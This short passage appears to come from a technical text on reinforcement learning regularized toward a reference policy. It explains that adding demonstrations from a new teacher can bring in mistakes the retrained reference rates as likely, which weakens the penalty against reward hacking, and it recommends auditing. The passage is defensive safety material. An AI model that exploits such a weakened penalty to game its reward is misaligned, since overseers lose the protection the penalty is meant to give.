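Demonstrations from a new teacher can also weaken protection by introducing mistakes that the original demonstrator never made. The retrained reference assigns those mistakes a high probability, so the penalty no longer discourages them. Designers should check new demonstrations against the true reward before adding them, and repeat the audits of the reference policy afterward.
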